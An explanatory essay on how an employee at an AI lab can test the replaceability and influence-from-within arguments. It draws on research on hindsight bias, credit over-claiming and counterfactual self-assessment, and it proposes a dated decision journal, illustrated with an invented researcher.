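# Keeping a record of one's actual counterfactual impact inside an AI lab

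## Which claims about working at an AI lab can a personal record test?

AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of their employees believe the technology could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Those who stay often say they do so because someone else would do the job anyway, or because they make the lab safer from inside. Both are largely factual claims, so a person who relies on them can at least partly check them by writing down what she expects and later comparing it with what happened.

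Judith Marr, an invented researcher, joins the team at an AI lab that tests whether new models can do dangerous things, such as help with a cyberattack. The lab starts these tests after its executives have fixed a release date, so a bad result comes too late to change much. Marr expects that within eighteen months she will get the lab to run the tests before it sets the date. The teams that train the models can also use the testing software she will write to find weaknesses and make the next model more capable. Marr thinks the lab's work is dangerous. She has told friends that the lab would have hired someone just like her if she had said no, and also that she will do more good inside than outside.

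Marr's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had she not been there, or not acted. If a new law requires the lab to reverse the order of its tests, her counterfactual impact on that change is close to zero, however well she argued for it. She can estimate this difference by keeping an impact record, in which she makes dated entries, forecasts her own influence and later scores the forecasts against events. The record's basic component is a decision journal, where she logs each decision before she knows the outcome, along with her reasons, expectations and level of confidence.

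### The replaceability argument

According to the replaceability argument, taking a job adds little harm because someone else would otherwise do the same work. The argument was an early idea of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. Co-founder Benjamin Todd restated it in the organisation's 2015 article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations appears to save 100 lives, but another surgeon would probably have taken the post if she hadn't, so her true impact is smaller than 100.

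To bring the figure down to nearly zero, the argument needs four premises:

1. The employer would fill the post.
2. The replacement would be about as able.
3. The replacement would act much the same in the job.
4. Whatever the displaced candidate does instead does not matter.

Let H be the lives the surgeon saves, p the chance that the hospital would otherwise have filled the post, R the lives her replacement would have saved in it, and E the lives that this person saves elsewhere after losing the post to her. Her counterfactual impact is then H − p(R − E). If the hospital would certainly have hired someone who saved the same 100 lives, and who now saves nobody elsewhere, her impact is 0. With less extreme but equally invented values of H = 100, p = 0.8, R = 90 and E = 30, it is 100 − 0.8 × (90 − 30), or 52 lives.

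Todd made a similar case when he backed away from the stronger uses of the replaceability argument. He wrote that replaceability shows only that true impact is lower than apparent impact, not by how much. Even if true impact is half of apparent impact, half of a large harm is still a large harm. He doubted that the difference is usually large, because the employer may find nobody else at the same salary, the person who got the offer is probably better than the next candidate, and the next candidate, if not hired, goes on to do something else. He also conceded that 80,000 Hours had at times presented a misleadingly simple version of the argument and had used it as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs, and he apologised.

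For Marr, H is partly harm, so the fourth premise can count against her. If the candidate she displaced takes a similar job at a rival lab, E is also harm, and the industry has gained a worker.

In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, the programmer and blogger Ben Kuhn disputed the first premise, arguing that many firms do not have a fixed number of seats. His example was the trading firm Jane Street, which by his account hired as many qualified people as it could find. Someone who joins such a firm adds an employee instead of taking another person's place. For other firms, Kuhn used the textbook model of supply and demand, in which one more willing worker raises total employment by e<sub>d</sub>/(e<sub>s</sub> + e<sub>d</sub>). Here e<sub>d</sub> is how strongly firms' hiring responds to wages, and e<sub>s</sub> is how strongly workers' willingness to take jobs responds to them. With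 a fixed number of seats, e<sub>d</sub> is zero and the newcomer adds nothing to total employment. Where firms hire everyone who qualifies, e<sub>d</sub> is in effect infinite and the newcomer raises total employment by one.

In a comment under Kuhn's post, Todd put the usual figure between 0.2 and 0.8. Another commenter, Paul, thought Kuhn's hire-everyone case was less special than it looked, since somebody has to set the bar for who qualifies. That bar tends to rise as people enter a field and fall as they leave, which offsets part of what each person adds. This seems right over a few years, though perhaps not over a few months. Neither man had data from AI labs, and Todd's range is so wide that it is mainly useful for ruling out the extremes.

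The fullest treatment of labs specifically is 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, updated August 2024), which rates the replaceability argument as fairly weak. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that a shortage of talent is holding the labs back, in which case an extra recruit means extra work done. An offer is also some evidence that the recruit will do the job better than the next person in line, which would mean more harm if the job is harmful. The review adds that replaceability is usually too hard to model to matter much in the decision. That is probably true for an applicant, but someone who already holds the post can judge it better because she can see how long neighbouring vacancies stay open and who fills them.

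The argument often takes a different form inside the labs. Joe Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, described safety researchers who feel trapped because less conscientious people will take their place if they stop. This version depends on the replacement acting worse, rather than much the same, so it belongs with the claim to influence and needs the same evidence. Marr has been using both versions. If the lab would have hired someone just like her, that person would also have pressed for earlier tests, and her influence is as replaceable as her code. She could still hold that she is replaceable as a programmer and unusual as an advocate, but those are two claims about her replacement, and she should record them separately.

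### The influence-from-within argument

According to the influence-from-within argument, a concerned person does more good by changing a lab from inside than by staying out or leaving. It also breaks into premises, and they form a chain:

1. She has access to the decisions that matter.
2. The people who make them listen to her.
3. A change follows.
4. The change lasts.
5. It would not have come anyway.
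6. It outweighs what her work adds to the danger.

The premises of an argument like this are less likely to all be true than any one of them is. If Marr gives each of the first five a 70% chance, assuming in each case that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17%. That may still be worth a career if the change is large enough, but people tend to sound much more confident than that when they talk about changing a place from inside.

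Yoshua Bengio, whose research on deep learning helped make today's models possible, argued against staying in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to lab researchers from October 2026. He wrote that safety efforts at the companies are not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that they sometimes conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He asked safety-minded staff to leave and join groups without shareholders, including LawZero, the non-profit he founded, so he is recruiting from the people he addresses. He also described his own past as a case of motivated reasoning, in which he believed what he needed to believe to continue work he loved.

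Bengio nonetheless granted that there are real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have vastly more information and more resources than the public. That concession covers only part of the first premise, because Marr may read every internal report on a model and still have no say in when the lab releases it. Bengio's main charge concerns the safety staff of all the labs taken together, so it could still be true even if Marr got her tests moved.

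In Shlegeris and Anders's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, gives a median guess that a lab's private information would be about as useful to a well-connected outsider like himself as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Employees learn mostly about their own company, and not all of it, since labs keep some projects closed to other staff. He considers knowledge of how labs train and correct their models the most valuable part. The estimate leaves out other benefits, such as early use of new models, and he expects insiders' information advantage to grow if AI begins to speed up AI research sharply. It is one person's guess, though the lab staff he asked gave similar figures. If it is roughly right, information alone is a weak reason to join a lab, and the case for working there has to depend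 on resources and influence over decisions.

80,000 Hours is cautious about that voice. Its review favours some safety jobs at labs, where researchers get stronger models, more computing power and better collaborators than they would outside. But it advises that influencing a company's culture or decisions should probably not be a big reason to take a role, only a bonus for people who expect to do good there in other ways. It says internal complaints, and even resignations, will in many cases make no difference and may backfire. 80,000 Hours also guesses that criticism carries far more weight when it comes from a high performer, so a concerned employee should spend almost all her working time on doing her job well. This is difficult for anyone whose ordinary work is part of the problem. If Marr writes better software, her managers will listen to her more readily, but she may also be giving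 more help to the teams that train the models.

Shlegeris is more hopeful, within narrow limits. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), he imagined a careless lab with ten employees who take seriously the danger of AI systems acting against human intentions. He thought they could reduce the risk substantially if their measures needed few resources and made little work for others, because the company would undo anything that got in the way of someone else's job. Several commenters considered even this too optimistic. One argued that almost no useful measure leaves everyone else's work untouched, and suggested that the ten might get about 0.3% of the lab's computing power rather than the 3% Shlegeris had imagined. The exchange is a thought experiment, and neither side counted real cases, but it identifies a likely way for influence to fail. A lab may readily adopt a measure and then drop it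 the first time it delays somebody, so the claim that a measure will last is a separate premise from the claim that it will be adopted.

It is also hard to tell how much credit an employee deserves for a change at her lab. In 2023, Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy", a set of commitments that tie the development of stronger models to stronger safeguards. Within about a year, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had comparable policies, and 80,000 Hours believes that Anthropic's example influenced them. Suppose an employee at OpenAI or Google DeepMind had spent that year arguing for such a policy. She had access, may have been heard, and saw a lasting change follow, but she might have made no difference or have moved the date by a month.

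The last premise is that the benefit outweighs the harm, and people have found ways to make the harm look small. The 80,000 Hours review quotes an anonymous adviser who reasoned that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more person working on AI capabilities adds only 1/6,000. 80,000 Hours is wary of this argument because people can use it to justify unethical acts. The fraction also depends heavily on the comparison group, since the same person would be one of only 60 on a team that trains a leading model, a share a hundred times as large. 80,000 Hours thinks the overwhelming majority of roles at these companies probably speed up the development of dangerous systems. Safety research can also do this. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made models easier to control and arguably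 sped up the whole field.

People also have reasons to believe in inside influence that are unrelated to whether it works. In *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, Raymond Douglas (2026) argued that funding and status pull people concerned about AI safety towards building trust with the labs and away from public pressure on them. His examples include junior safety researchers who hold back from criticising labs, and reports of people who apply to safety fellowships mainly as a quick route to a lab job. Much of this is his impression of a community he knows, but it suggests that belief in inside influence would be common even if it were mostly false. It does not show that any given insider is wrong about her influence.

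### What each premise predicts

On the day she joins, Marr can list what she would expect to see if each premise were true. She can then look for those things, even though nobody can observe what the lab would have been like without her.

| Premise | What Marr would expect to see if it holds | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The lab would fill the post | Colleagues who leave soon get successors at similar pay | Posts stay open for months, or the lab hires everyone who qualifies |
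| The replacement would be about as able | The hiring manager had a close second choice | The search ran long and the second choice fell well short |
| The replacement would act much the same | People in similar posts make the same proposals without her prompting | Nobody raises the timing of tests when she is absent |
| The displaced candidate's other work does not matter | That person takes a job with no bearing on AI risk | That person joins a rival lab, or an outside safety group |
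| She has access to decisions | She sees release plans while executives can still change them | She learns of them from the announcement |
| Decision-makers listen | They answer her proposal or put it on an agenda | Nobody replies |
| A change follows | Tests start before anyone sets a release date | The old order continues |
| The change lasts | The new order survives the next rushed release | The lab makes an exception at the first delay |
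| It would not have come anyway | Nobody else was working on it, and no law or rival made it likely | A similar plan existed before she arrived |
| It outweighs the danger her work adds | The training teams make little use of her software | They credit it with making models more capable |

These signs differ in strength. Marr can see for herself whether she was in the meeting and whether the tests moved. She can only infer what the lab would have done without her, often from people with reasons to be kind. A manager who wants to keep her, for example, is unlikely to say that the second choice was just as good. Todd recommended asking an employer outright what it would do if it could not hire you, and the answer is useful, preferably from someone with nothing to gain by flattery. The final row is the weakest. Marr can record who used her software and for what, but how much a more capable model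 adds to the chance of a catastrophe is a matter of judgement.

People sometimes write such expectations down. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why he was joining a company that he thinks has a serious chance of playing a part in human extinction. He hoped to help design the document that describes how Anthropic's models should behave. He also named conditions for leaving. If he came to feel that he could not do roughly the amount and type of public writing he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. This condition is close to testable, but it depends on how he will feel, and someone else could check it if it specified a number of essays and a date.

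One employee's record can't test some versions of the two arguments. Carlsmith holds that the only viable justifications for trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, appeal to the possibility that someone else will build it anyway, which is the replaceability argument applied to a whole company. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and whom Bengio quotes, described colleagues who similarly accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as possible. Whether a rival would fill the gap left by an entire lab depends on investors, governments and competitors. Marr could keep a detailed record of how her own team replaces people and still learn nothing about whether a rival would replace the lab.

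### The moral question that remains

A record can test only the empirical premises, not whether it is wrong to take part in harmful work when one is replaceable. Todd gave the example of a hitman who is about to shoot someone. It would still be wrong to shoot the victim just beforehand, although the victim dies either way. He noted that most moral theories that look beyond consequences agree. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that if you believe the work at AI labs is harmful overall, there is a strong common-sense case for not doing it yourself, even if it will get done regardless.

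The same gap exists for claims about influence. Carlsmith says that even if working at a harmful institution has good effects, that does not settle whether it is permissible. His intuition is that for some people he knows at AI companies, the work both has good effects and is permissible. Others with the same facts would disagree, and more facts of the kind Marr can collect would not resolve the disagreement. Even if her journal showed, as clearly as a journal can, that the lab had an equally able candidate ready to write the same software, someone who thinks it wrong to help build these systems would still say that she should not have written it.

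## Why not simply look back and judge how much difference one made?

Marr could save time by keeping no record and judging her impact from memory after eighteen months, but that judgment would be weak evidence. She would have to remember what she had expected and what she and others did, and then work out what the lab would have done without her. Researchers have tested people on both tasks and found that they do badly.

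### Remembering what one expected

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know how something turned out, to believe they saw it coming more clearly than they did. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, showed that it distorts people's memory of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, they asked students at two Israeli universities to estimate the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of a trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once or the Americans and Soviets agreeing on a joint space programme.

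The students did not know that there would be a second round. The psychologists gave some of them the same questionnaire about two weeks later, and others after several months, and asked them to fill in the same probabilities as before. Anyone who had forgotten a figure was to give the one they would have given on the eve of the trip. A last form asked each student which of the events they believed had happened. The students often disagreed with one another and with the newspapers.

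For each student, Fischhoff and Beyth counted how many remembered probabilities had moved towards the outcome and how many had moved away from it. For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of students mostly remembered giving a higher probability than they actually had (67% after two weeks and 84% after a gap of months). For events they believed had not happened, only 57% mostly remembered giving a lower probability, which is close to chance.

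The typical error was large. When students believed an event had happened, the probability they remembered giving it was roughly 54 + 0.37x, where x is the original probability in per cent, so they remembered a 20% forecast as about 61%. That figure is rough because few unlikely events happened. When students believed an event had not happened, the remembered probability was roughly 7 + 0.63x, so they remembered a 20% forecast as about 20%. Bernstein (2016), in a review of research on hindsight bias, gives the example of students who had thought it unlikely that Nixon would meet Mao and later recalled thinking it likely.

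Later research has confirmed the effect. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found an average effect of about 0.39 standard deviations, which is modest but consistent. The bias also affects how people remember their earlier beliefs about plain facts. In an experiment by Fischhoff, described by Blank and colleagues, people who had learned that the story of Aladdin came from Persia remembered having been more confident of this than they had been.

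Fischhoff and Beyth suggested that people start from what they now know and adjust backwards too little. Changing one's mind after the event can be reasonable. If an urn holds an unknown mix of red and blue balls and the first four draws give two of each, a blue ball on the fifth draw is some evidence that blue is the more common colour. Similarly, Marr may learn from a change in the lab's procedure that its executives were more open to persuasion than she had thought, but only if she remembers her earlier view.

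The students misremembered their forecasts in a way that removed most of their surprises. They believed that 10% of the events they had rated impossible had happened, as had 16% of those they had rated at 5%. But hardly any of the events they remembered rating below 30% had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth worried that such errors could hinder learning. Someone who gave an event a 30% chance, sees it happen and remembers having said 50% may resolve to prepare better for 50% events, and will then be surprised again by the next 30% event.

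Hindsight bias can lead a person to overestimate or underestimate her own impact. If the lab moves its tests, Marr may remember always being confident that she would win the argument, and credit her own skill. Or she may come to feel that the change was bound to happen and that her arguments made no difference. Fischhoff called this growing sense of inevitability "creeping determinism". If she had written down a 30% chance on the day she joined, she would at least know that neither outcome had seemed likely to her then.

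She needs to keep a record of her forecast as well as make it. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked students who had made no forecasts before the trips what they would have predicted. Their answers leaned towards the outcomes about as much as those of the students who had given numbers beforehand. Keeping notes may not weaken the bias itself, but someone with a dated note can look the number up.

### Remembering one's share of the work

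People also tend to claim too much credit for what they do with others. In *Egocentric Biases in Availability and Attribution* (1979), Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly separately asked the husband and wife in 37 married couples how responsible they were for each of 20 household activities. If both were accurate, their shares would add up to 100%, but on 16 of the 20 activities the average total was higher. This was true of causing arguments as well as making breakfast, so vanity can't be the whole explanation. Spouses also gave more examples of their own contributions than of their partner's. Ross and Sicoly concluded that people overstate their share partly because they recall their own efforts more easily.

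The problem gets worse in larger groups. In *Many Hands Make Overlooked Work*, Juliana Schroeder, Eugene Caruso and Nicholas Epley (2016) surveyed academic authors and business students in study groups, then varied group size in experiments. The larger the group, the further its members' claimed shares of the work exceeded 100% in total, because each member had more of other people's work to overlook. The excess shrank when members had to consider explicitly what the others had contributed.

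A simple model with an invented number shows how their explanation works. Suppose n people contribute equally, and each notices all of her own work but only half of everyone else's. Each person then claims a share of 1/(1 + 0.5(n − 1)). In a pair, each claims 67%, and the claims add up to 133%. In a group of twenty, each claims only 9.5%, but her true share is 5%, and the claims add up to 190%. A release decision at an AI lab may easily involve twenty people, many of whom Marr never meets.

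These studies measure shares of the work, which differ from counterfactual impact. If the lab needed both Marr's software and a colleague's access to the executives before it would move its tests, each of them could truthfully say that the change depended on her. Claims of counterfactual impact can therefore add up to more than 100% without anyone being wrong. The bias still matters to Marr, because if she has forgotten who else was working on the change, she is unlikely to ask what the lab would have done without her.

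### When people underestimate their influence

There is also evidence of the opposite error. In *If You Need Help, Just Ask*, Francis Flynn and Vanessa Lake (2008) had students guess how many people they would have to ask for a small favour, then approach strangers on campus. To get five strangers to fill in a questionnaire, the students expected to ask about twenty people but needed to ask about ten. Flynn and Lake argue that people who ask for a favour think about how much trouble it will be for the other person, and give too little weight to how awkward it is to refuse someone face to face.

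Lake, who now publishes as Vanessa Bohns, reviewed this research in *(Mis)Understanding Our Influence Over Others* (2016) and reported the same pattern for several other kinds of request, including requests to do something wrong, such as defacing a library book. Much of the evidence comes from her and her collaborators, and most of the requests were small and between strangers.

Marr might well underestimate how many colleagues would agree to read her proposal or try her software. The research offers much less support for optimism about the release date. An executive who refuses to delay a product has a strong reason and plenty of practice, so embarrassment about refusing will have little effect. The research also concerns what people expect before they ask, whereas the studies of over-claiming concern what they say afterwards. Marr could make both mistakes over the same proposal, expecting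 too little from her request in March and claiming too much credit for the result in December. She therefore can't correct her memory with a fixed discount, such as halving the influence she thinks she had.

### Judging what would have happened otherwise

Even if Marr remembered every meeting perfectly, she would still have to estimate what the lab would have done without her, which she can't observe. Economists can check estimates of this kind when researchers have chosen at random which applicants enter a programme. The applicants left out show, on average, what would have happened to the participants without the programme. Researchers can then ask the participants how much the programme helped and compare their answers with the measured effect.

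*Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2005) makes this comparison for the programme set up under the Job Training Partnership Act, then the main federal source of job training for disadvantaged Americans. In the late 1980s, an official study randomly assigned 20,601 applicants at 16 sites, usually giving two-thirds of them access to the programme. About eighteen months later, interviewers asked those who had taken part in the programme whether it had helped them "get a job or perform better on the job". Smith, Whalley and Wilcox compared these answers with the experimental results for four groups in a 2012 presentation with the same title.

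| Group | Said the programme had helped | Measured effect on earnings over 18 months (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult men | 63% | +$538 (379) |
| Adult women | 65% | +$751 (236) |
| Young men | 67% | −$777 (463) |
| Young women | 72% | −$45 (295) |

Only the effect for adult women is clearly different from zero. The programme seems, if anything, to have lowered the young men's earnings, yet they were more positive about it than either group of adults. The effects on employment were also small. Assuming the programme did not change how trainees ranked relative to one another, it improved employment for at most a few per cent of them, but well over half said it had helped.

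Four groups are too few to establish a pattern, so the economists also estimated the effect on individuals in two ways. First, they used the experimental data to predict how much a person would gain from the programme, based on characteristics such as schooling and work history. Second, they ranked the trainees and the control group separately by earnings and took the difference between people at the same rank. Neither estimate was consistently related to the trainees' own answers. With the ranking method, positive answers became more common as the estimated effect rose among adult women, with a correlation of 0.77, but there was almost no relationship among adult men and a negative one among young men and young women. At the lowest ranks, where trainees had earned nothing in eighteen months, more than half of each group still said the programme had helped.

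The trainees may not have been as wrong as this makes them look. Some may have been thinking of the quality of a job, or of work they expected to find later. Average gains also don't show how many people benefited. If a tenth of one group gains $1,000 each and a fifth of another gains $400 each, the first group has the higher average gain, $100 against $80, but the second has twice as many people who can truthfully say they benefited. Smith and colleagues had to assume that such cases were not typical. Even so, the question was about jobs, and neither point seems to explain why so many people with no earnings answered positively.

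Smith and colleagues found that trainees were more likely to credit the programme if they had received more intensive services, were doing well in the labour market, or were doing better than before. None of these is the programme's effect. The economists suggested that people act as "lay scientists" who find it hard to work out what would have happened otherwise, so they use something easier to see instead.

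Marr could use the same substitutes. She may judge her influence by how hard she worked for the change, by whether the tests now come before the release date, or by how much more careful the lab seems than when she arrived. All three would look just as good if a new law had forced the lab to reorder its tests and she had played no part.

Even the comparison with how things were before depends on memory. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment in which Conway and Ross randomly assigned some students to a course in study methods that did not work (*Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had*, 1984). Afterward, the students who took it rated their study skills no higher than the other students rated theirs. The students who took it still reported an improvement, because they remembered being worse at the start than they had said at the time. Marr could make the same mistake about how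 careless the lab was before she joined. She could check her memory against a description written in her first week, but that would not show what caused any improvement since.

Better questions may help a little. In *Are Participants Good Evaluators?* (2021), Smith, Whalley and Wilcox reported on two more American programmes that researchers had tested by experiment. One gave intensive supported work to people such as school dropouts, former addicts and former prisoners, and again the participants' answers had essentially no relationship to the estimated effects. The other, a Connecticut welfare reform called Jobs First, set a time limit on benefits. Here the economists found a modest positive relationship, mainly among older participants, and suspected that the question's wording was responsible. The survey asked people whether they agreed that, because of the time limit, they went to work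 sooner than they otherwise would have. This question was about one outcome and one cause, and it directly mentioned the alternative. But Jobs First also differed from the other programmes in what it did and whom it served, so with three programmes the explanation is a guess.

The economists then proposed even more exact questions. In one, the respondent gives the percentage chance that she would have a job today if she had not taken part. In another, she imagines 100 people like herself for whom the programme was unexpectedly cancelled, and says how many of them now work at least 35 hours a week. Marr could similarly ask herself how many of 100 labs like hers would have earlier tests by now if nobody in her post had pressed for them. Answering would at least make her think about labs that changed without her, but she would have little to base the number on, so a precise answer could still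 be inaccurate.

David McKenzie, an economist at the World Bank, asked explicit questions of this kind to entrepreneurs in Nigeria who had entered a national business plan competition. *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (McKenzie 2015) had already evaluated the competition, which assigned US$36 million in grants at random, about US$50,000 to each winner. Three years after applying, winners who had wanted to start a firm were 37 percentage points more likely to be running one than similar applicants who had missed out. An effect that large should be easier to judge than most.

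In *Can business owners form accurate counterfactuals?*, McKenzie (2016) asked grant winners to estimate how they would have done without the grant, and the control group to estimate how they would have done with it. The control group was fairly accurate about how much a grant would have raised their chance of running a firm, but far too optimistic about how much it would have made the firm grow. The winners overestimated both effects, because they thought they would have done worse without the money than similar people without it actually did. The answers also didn't show which groups had gained most, so they were unreliable for ranking effects as well as for measuring them.

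Marr is in the winners' position because she took the job and has to imagine the lab without her. If she makes their mistake, she will picture a lab in which nobody else writes the tests or raises the question of their timing. The comparison is loose, because the entrepreneurs were judging a grant's effect on their own firms, which they knew well, while Marr has to judge her own effect on a large company that she sees only part of. Nobody assigns safety researchers to AI labs at random, so there is no direct measure of how wrong their estimates usually are. But it would be surprising if they found the task easier than the Nigerian business owners did.

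Even a good memory or diary cannot show Marr what would have happened without her, though a diary can preserve evidence about it that she would otherwise lose, such as the date she first heard that another team was planning the same change.

### One insider's recollection

Even a sincere look back can leave it unclear how much difference someone made. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Ivan Vendrov (2026) describes events between October 2022 and May 2023, when he held a junior role at the company, which then had about forty people. He published the memoir more than three years later, and warns readers that he wrote very little down at the time and is giving the gist of conversations. He also writes that the account leans towards emotionally intense moments, partly because he remembers them more clearly and partly because he can share them without going against the spirit of his confidentiality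 agreements. Even if he remembered everything, confidentiality would still limit what he could share. A former employee is least free to describe the meetings where a company settles its plans, which are also the meetings that would show whether he had any influence.

Vendrov recalls hearing that he could help set the strategy for "beneficial deployment", meaning how Anthropic would use its models. By November he had found that the company had already made most of these decisions. It was pursuing what he calls boring uses, such as automating customer support, because the revenue would help it raise money for bigger models and more research. In the same passage he describes the leadership as very responsive to criticism, so people may have listened to him even though he had no access to the decisions he had hoped to shape. But Vendrov does not say in the memoir which decisions were still open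 when he arrived or who made the others, and he may no longer know. If he had listed in his first week the choices he expected to influence, he could have checked the list in November.

Vendrov also names the moment when he decided to join, which came during a long talk in which one of Anthropic's founders told him that serious people in Washington were watching AI closely and trusted him. Vendrov says he recognised this moment "in retrospect", after the job had disappointed him and someone he met later had told him not to trust the same founder. His memory may be right, but the students who misremembered their forecasts about Nixon had far less at stake and, in some cases, had waited only two weeks.

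The memoir is one person's account of a few months, and Vendrov says it is not a description of what Anthropic is like. His colleagues might remember the period differently. He quotes twice from a journal he kept at the time. In one entry, written after his manager told him to work longer hours if he wanted time for projects he believed in, he supposed that this was what a high-performance environment looked like. In the other, he worried that AI assistants with the character of traumatised bureaucrats would make for a bad world, and wrote that he did not know how to stop it. The entries record his mood, but neither includes a forecast he could now compare with what happened.

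## What should be written down, and when?

Marr's record needs more structure than a journal like Vendrov's. She writes a statement in her first week and an entry before each attempt to influence a decision. She also keeps a running log of any work that helps make models more capable, and writes a review on dates she set in advance.

Farnam Street's *Decision Journal*, a template from a website about decision-making, is a reasonable place to start. It has fields for the situation, the alternatives the writer rejected, the expected outcomes with a probability for each, the time of day, and the writer's mood. But it suits people who make decisions themselves. Marr mostly tries to change what other people decide, so she also has to record who they are, what they would probably do if she said nothing, and what else might change their minds.

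### The starting statement

In the starting statement, Marr explains why she took the job, which offers she turned down, and what she expects to change. Her main forecast is that within eighteen months the lab will run its dangerous-capability tests before it sets a release date. She also notes what would persuade her that she was wrong to join.

She then describes the lab as she finds it, focusing on facts that people soon forget. For the last two releases, she can look up when the tests began and when the executives set the release date. She can also ask whether anyone has already proposed reversing the order. If a colleague drafted such a plan a year before she arrived, she can easily find out in her first week, but it will be much harder once the lab has adopted the change and several people remember thinking of it first.

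The statement should also include what Marr stands to gain by staying. In the comments under Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, an Anthropic employee who owns shares in the company reported arguing internally for commercially costly measures without noticing any influence from the shares. Another commenter replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. Neither could settle the question by introspection. If Marr records the value of her shares at the start and later marks which of her proposals would cost the lab money, she can at least see whether she held back more often on those.

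### An entry for one attempt

Four months after joining, Marr learns that the lab will soon set a release date for its next model. She wants it to finish the cyberattack test first. Before she contacts anyone, she fills in an entry, with details that are invented here:

| Field | Marr's entry, 1 March |
|---|---|
| Decision at issue | Whether the lab finishes the cyberattack test on the next model before it sets the release date |
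| Who decides | The chief executive and two other executives, at a meeting on 12 April. Marr's manager attends, but she does not |
| Likely course without her | They set the date on 12 April and the test starts about a week later, as with the last two models. Chance that the test comes first anyway: 15% |
| What she will do | By 15 March, send her manager and the head of product a two-page proposal for a four-day version of the test, which now takes ten days, and ask for a place on the agenda |
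| Expected result | The executives have the full test results when they set the date |
| Confidence | 35% |
| Rival causes | A government testing body has asked for early results. The security team may want the same change. The release may slip for other reasons, which would leave time for the test |
| Resolution rule | "Yes" if the test log shows a complete run on the final version of the model, dated before the executives' written decision on the release date. Runs on earlier versions and promises about later models do not count. If the executives have set no date by 30 June, the entry is void |
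| Review date | 30 June |

The resolution rule defines in advance what evidence will count as the forecast event having happened, and by what date. It is the easiest field to leave vague, and Farnam Street warns that vague terms let people wriggle out of their own decisions. If Marr had forecast only that the executives would "take testing more seriously", a friendly reply from one of them might have satisfied her. The rule in the table excludes two near misses that she would be tempted to count: a test on an earlier version, and a promise to do better next time.

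She will find the third row hardest to reconstruct once she has sent the proposal. Her guess of 15% may be poor, but she makes it before she has a result to defend or excuse.

Suppose the executives postpone their decision on 12 April because engineers have found a fault in the model. The engineers correct it within days, the team completes the test on the final version on 28 April, and the executives set the release date on 3 May. Under the rule, the answer is "yes", so Marr marks the event as having happened. But the test might have come first even if she had said nothing, so she also notes the delay, which she had listed as a rival cause. The rule only determines whether the event occurred, and she has to judge separately how much she contributed to it.

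For a small attempt, such as a remark to an executive in the lift, she can skip the full nine-field record and write one line with the date, the person, the request and the answer she expects. She needs a fixed definition of an attempt, such as asking someone with a say in a decision to choose differently. If she decides case by case, she may conclude that remarks that led nowhere didn't count.

### Failures, silences and withheld objections

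Marr's successes mean little unless she knows how many times she tried. Suppose she makes twelve attempts over eighteen months. The lab makes the change she wanted after three of them, refuses five, and never replies to the other four. If she logs only what worked, her record shows three successes out of three instead of three out of twelve, or 25%. She can't recover the total number of attempts later if she has left out the failures.

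Unanswered proposals are particularly easy to lose track of because they don't fail at a definite moment. The review date is partly meant to prevent this. If nobody has replied by 30 June, she records that instead of leaving the entry open.

She should also log the objections she never made. Suppose she let pass eight more decisions that she thought wrong. Then the lab changed only three of the twenty decisions she wanted to change, or 15%, after she objected. She can also use the eight as a rough comparison. If the executives reversed two of them anyway, that is 25%, the same rate as when she objected (three of twelve). This would be a reason to doubt that all three successes were hers. It would not prove that her objections were useless, since the numbers are tiny and she chose when to speak. She may have kept quiet when somebody else was already objecting.

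A withheld objection leaves no email or meeting note, so she needs a regular reminder to record it. Every Friday, she could write down whether she had disagreed with something that week and said nothing, and why. If she hadn't, she could write "Nothing this week", because a blank page might also mean she forgot to fill it in.

There are often good reasons to hold back. Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would not see it as his duty to speak out every time he disagreed with the company. This is sensible for someone who wants colleagues to keep listening, but it means readers can't take his silence on a subject as agreement. Marr could likewise lose track of how often she holds back. She might decide each week, correctly, to save her credibility for something more important, and find after eighteen months that she had never used it.

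Many employees already keep a file of achievements for their performance reviews, but it is unlikely to be an adequate impact record. Because the file is meant to persuade a manager, it will usually leave out failed proposals and colleagues who would have done the same work. It may also include harms. If the teams that train the models adopt Marr's testing software, she will list this as an achievement in her performance file, even though she may have to list it as a harm in her impact record.

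### Work that speeds up capabilities

For each piece of work that may make models more capable, Marr records the date, what she supplied, who used it and for what, and how long they would have needed without it. An entry might read: "On 14 February, I gave a training team access to the testing software, which they will use to find weaknesses in the next model. Their lead says they would have built something similar in six weeks." Her counterfactual impact is closer to a six-week head start than to the whole value of the software. The lead's estimate may be wrong, but he has less reason to flatter her about this than about most things.

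The log should include help she gives in passing, such as fixing a bug or interviewing an applicant for a training team. People often find new uses for software after its author hands it over, so she needs to ask again at each review how it is being used.

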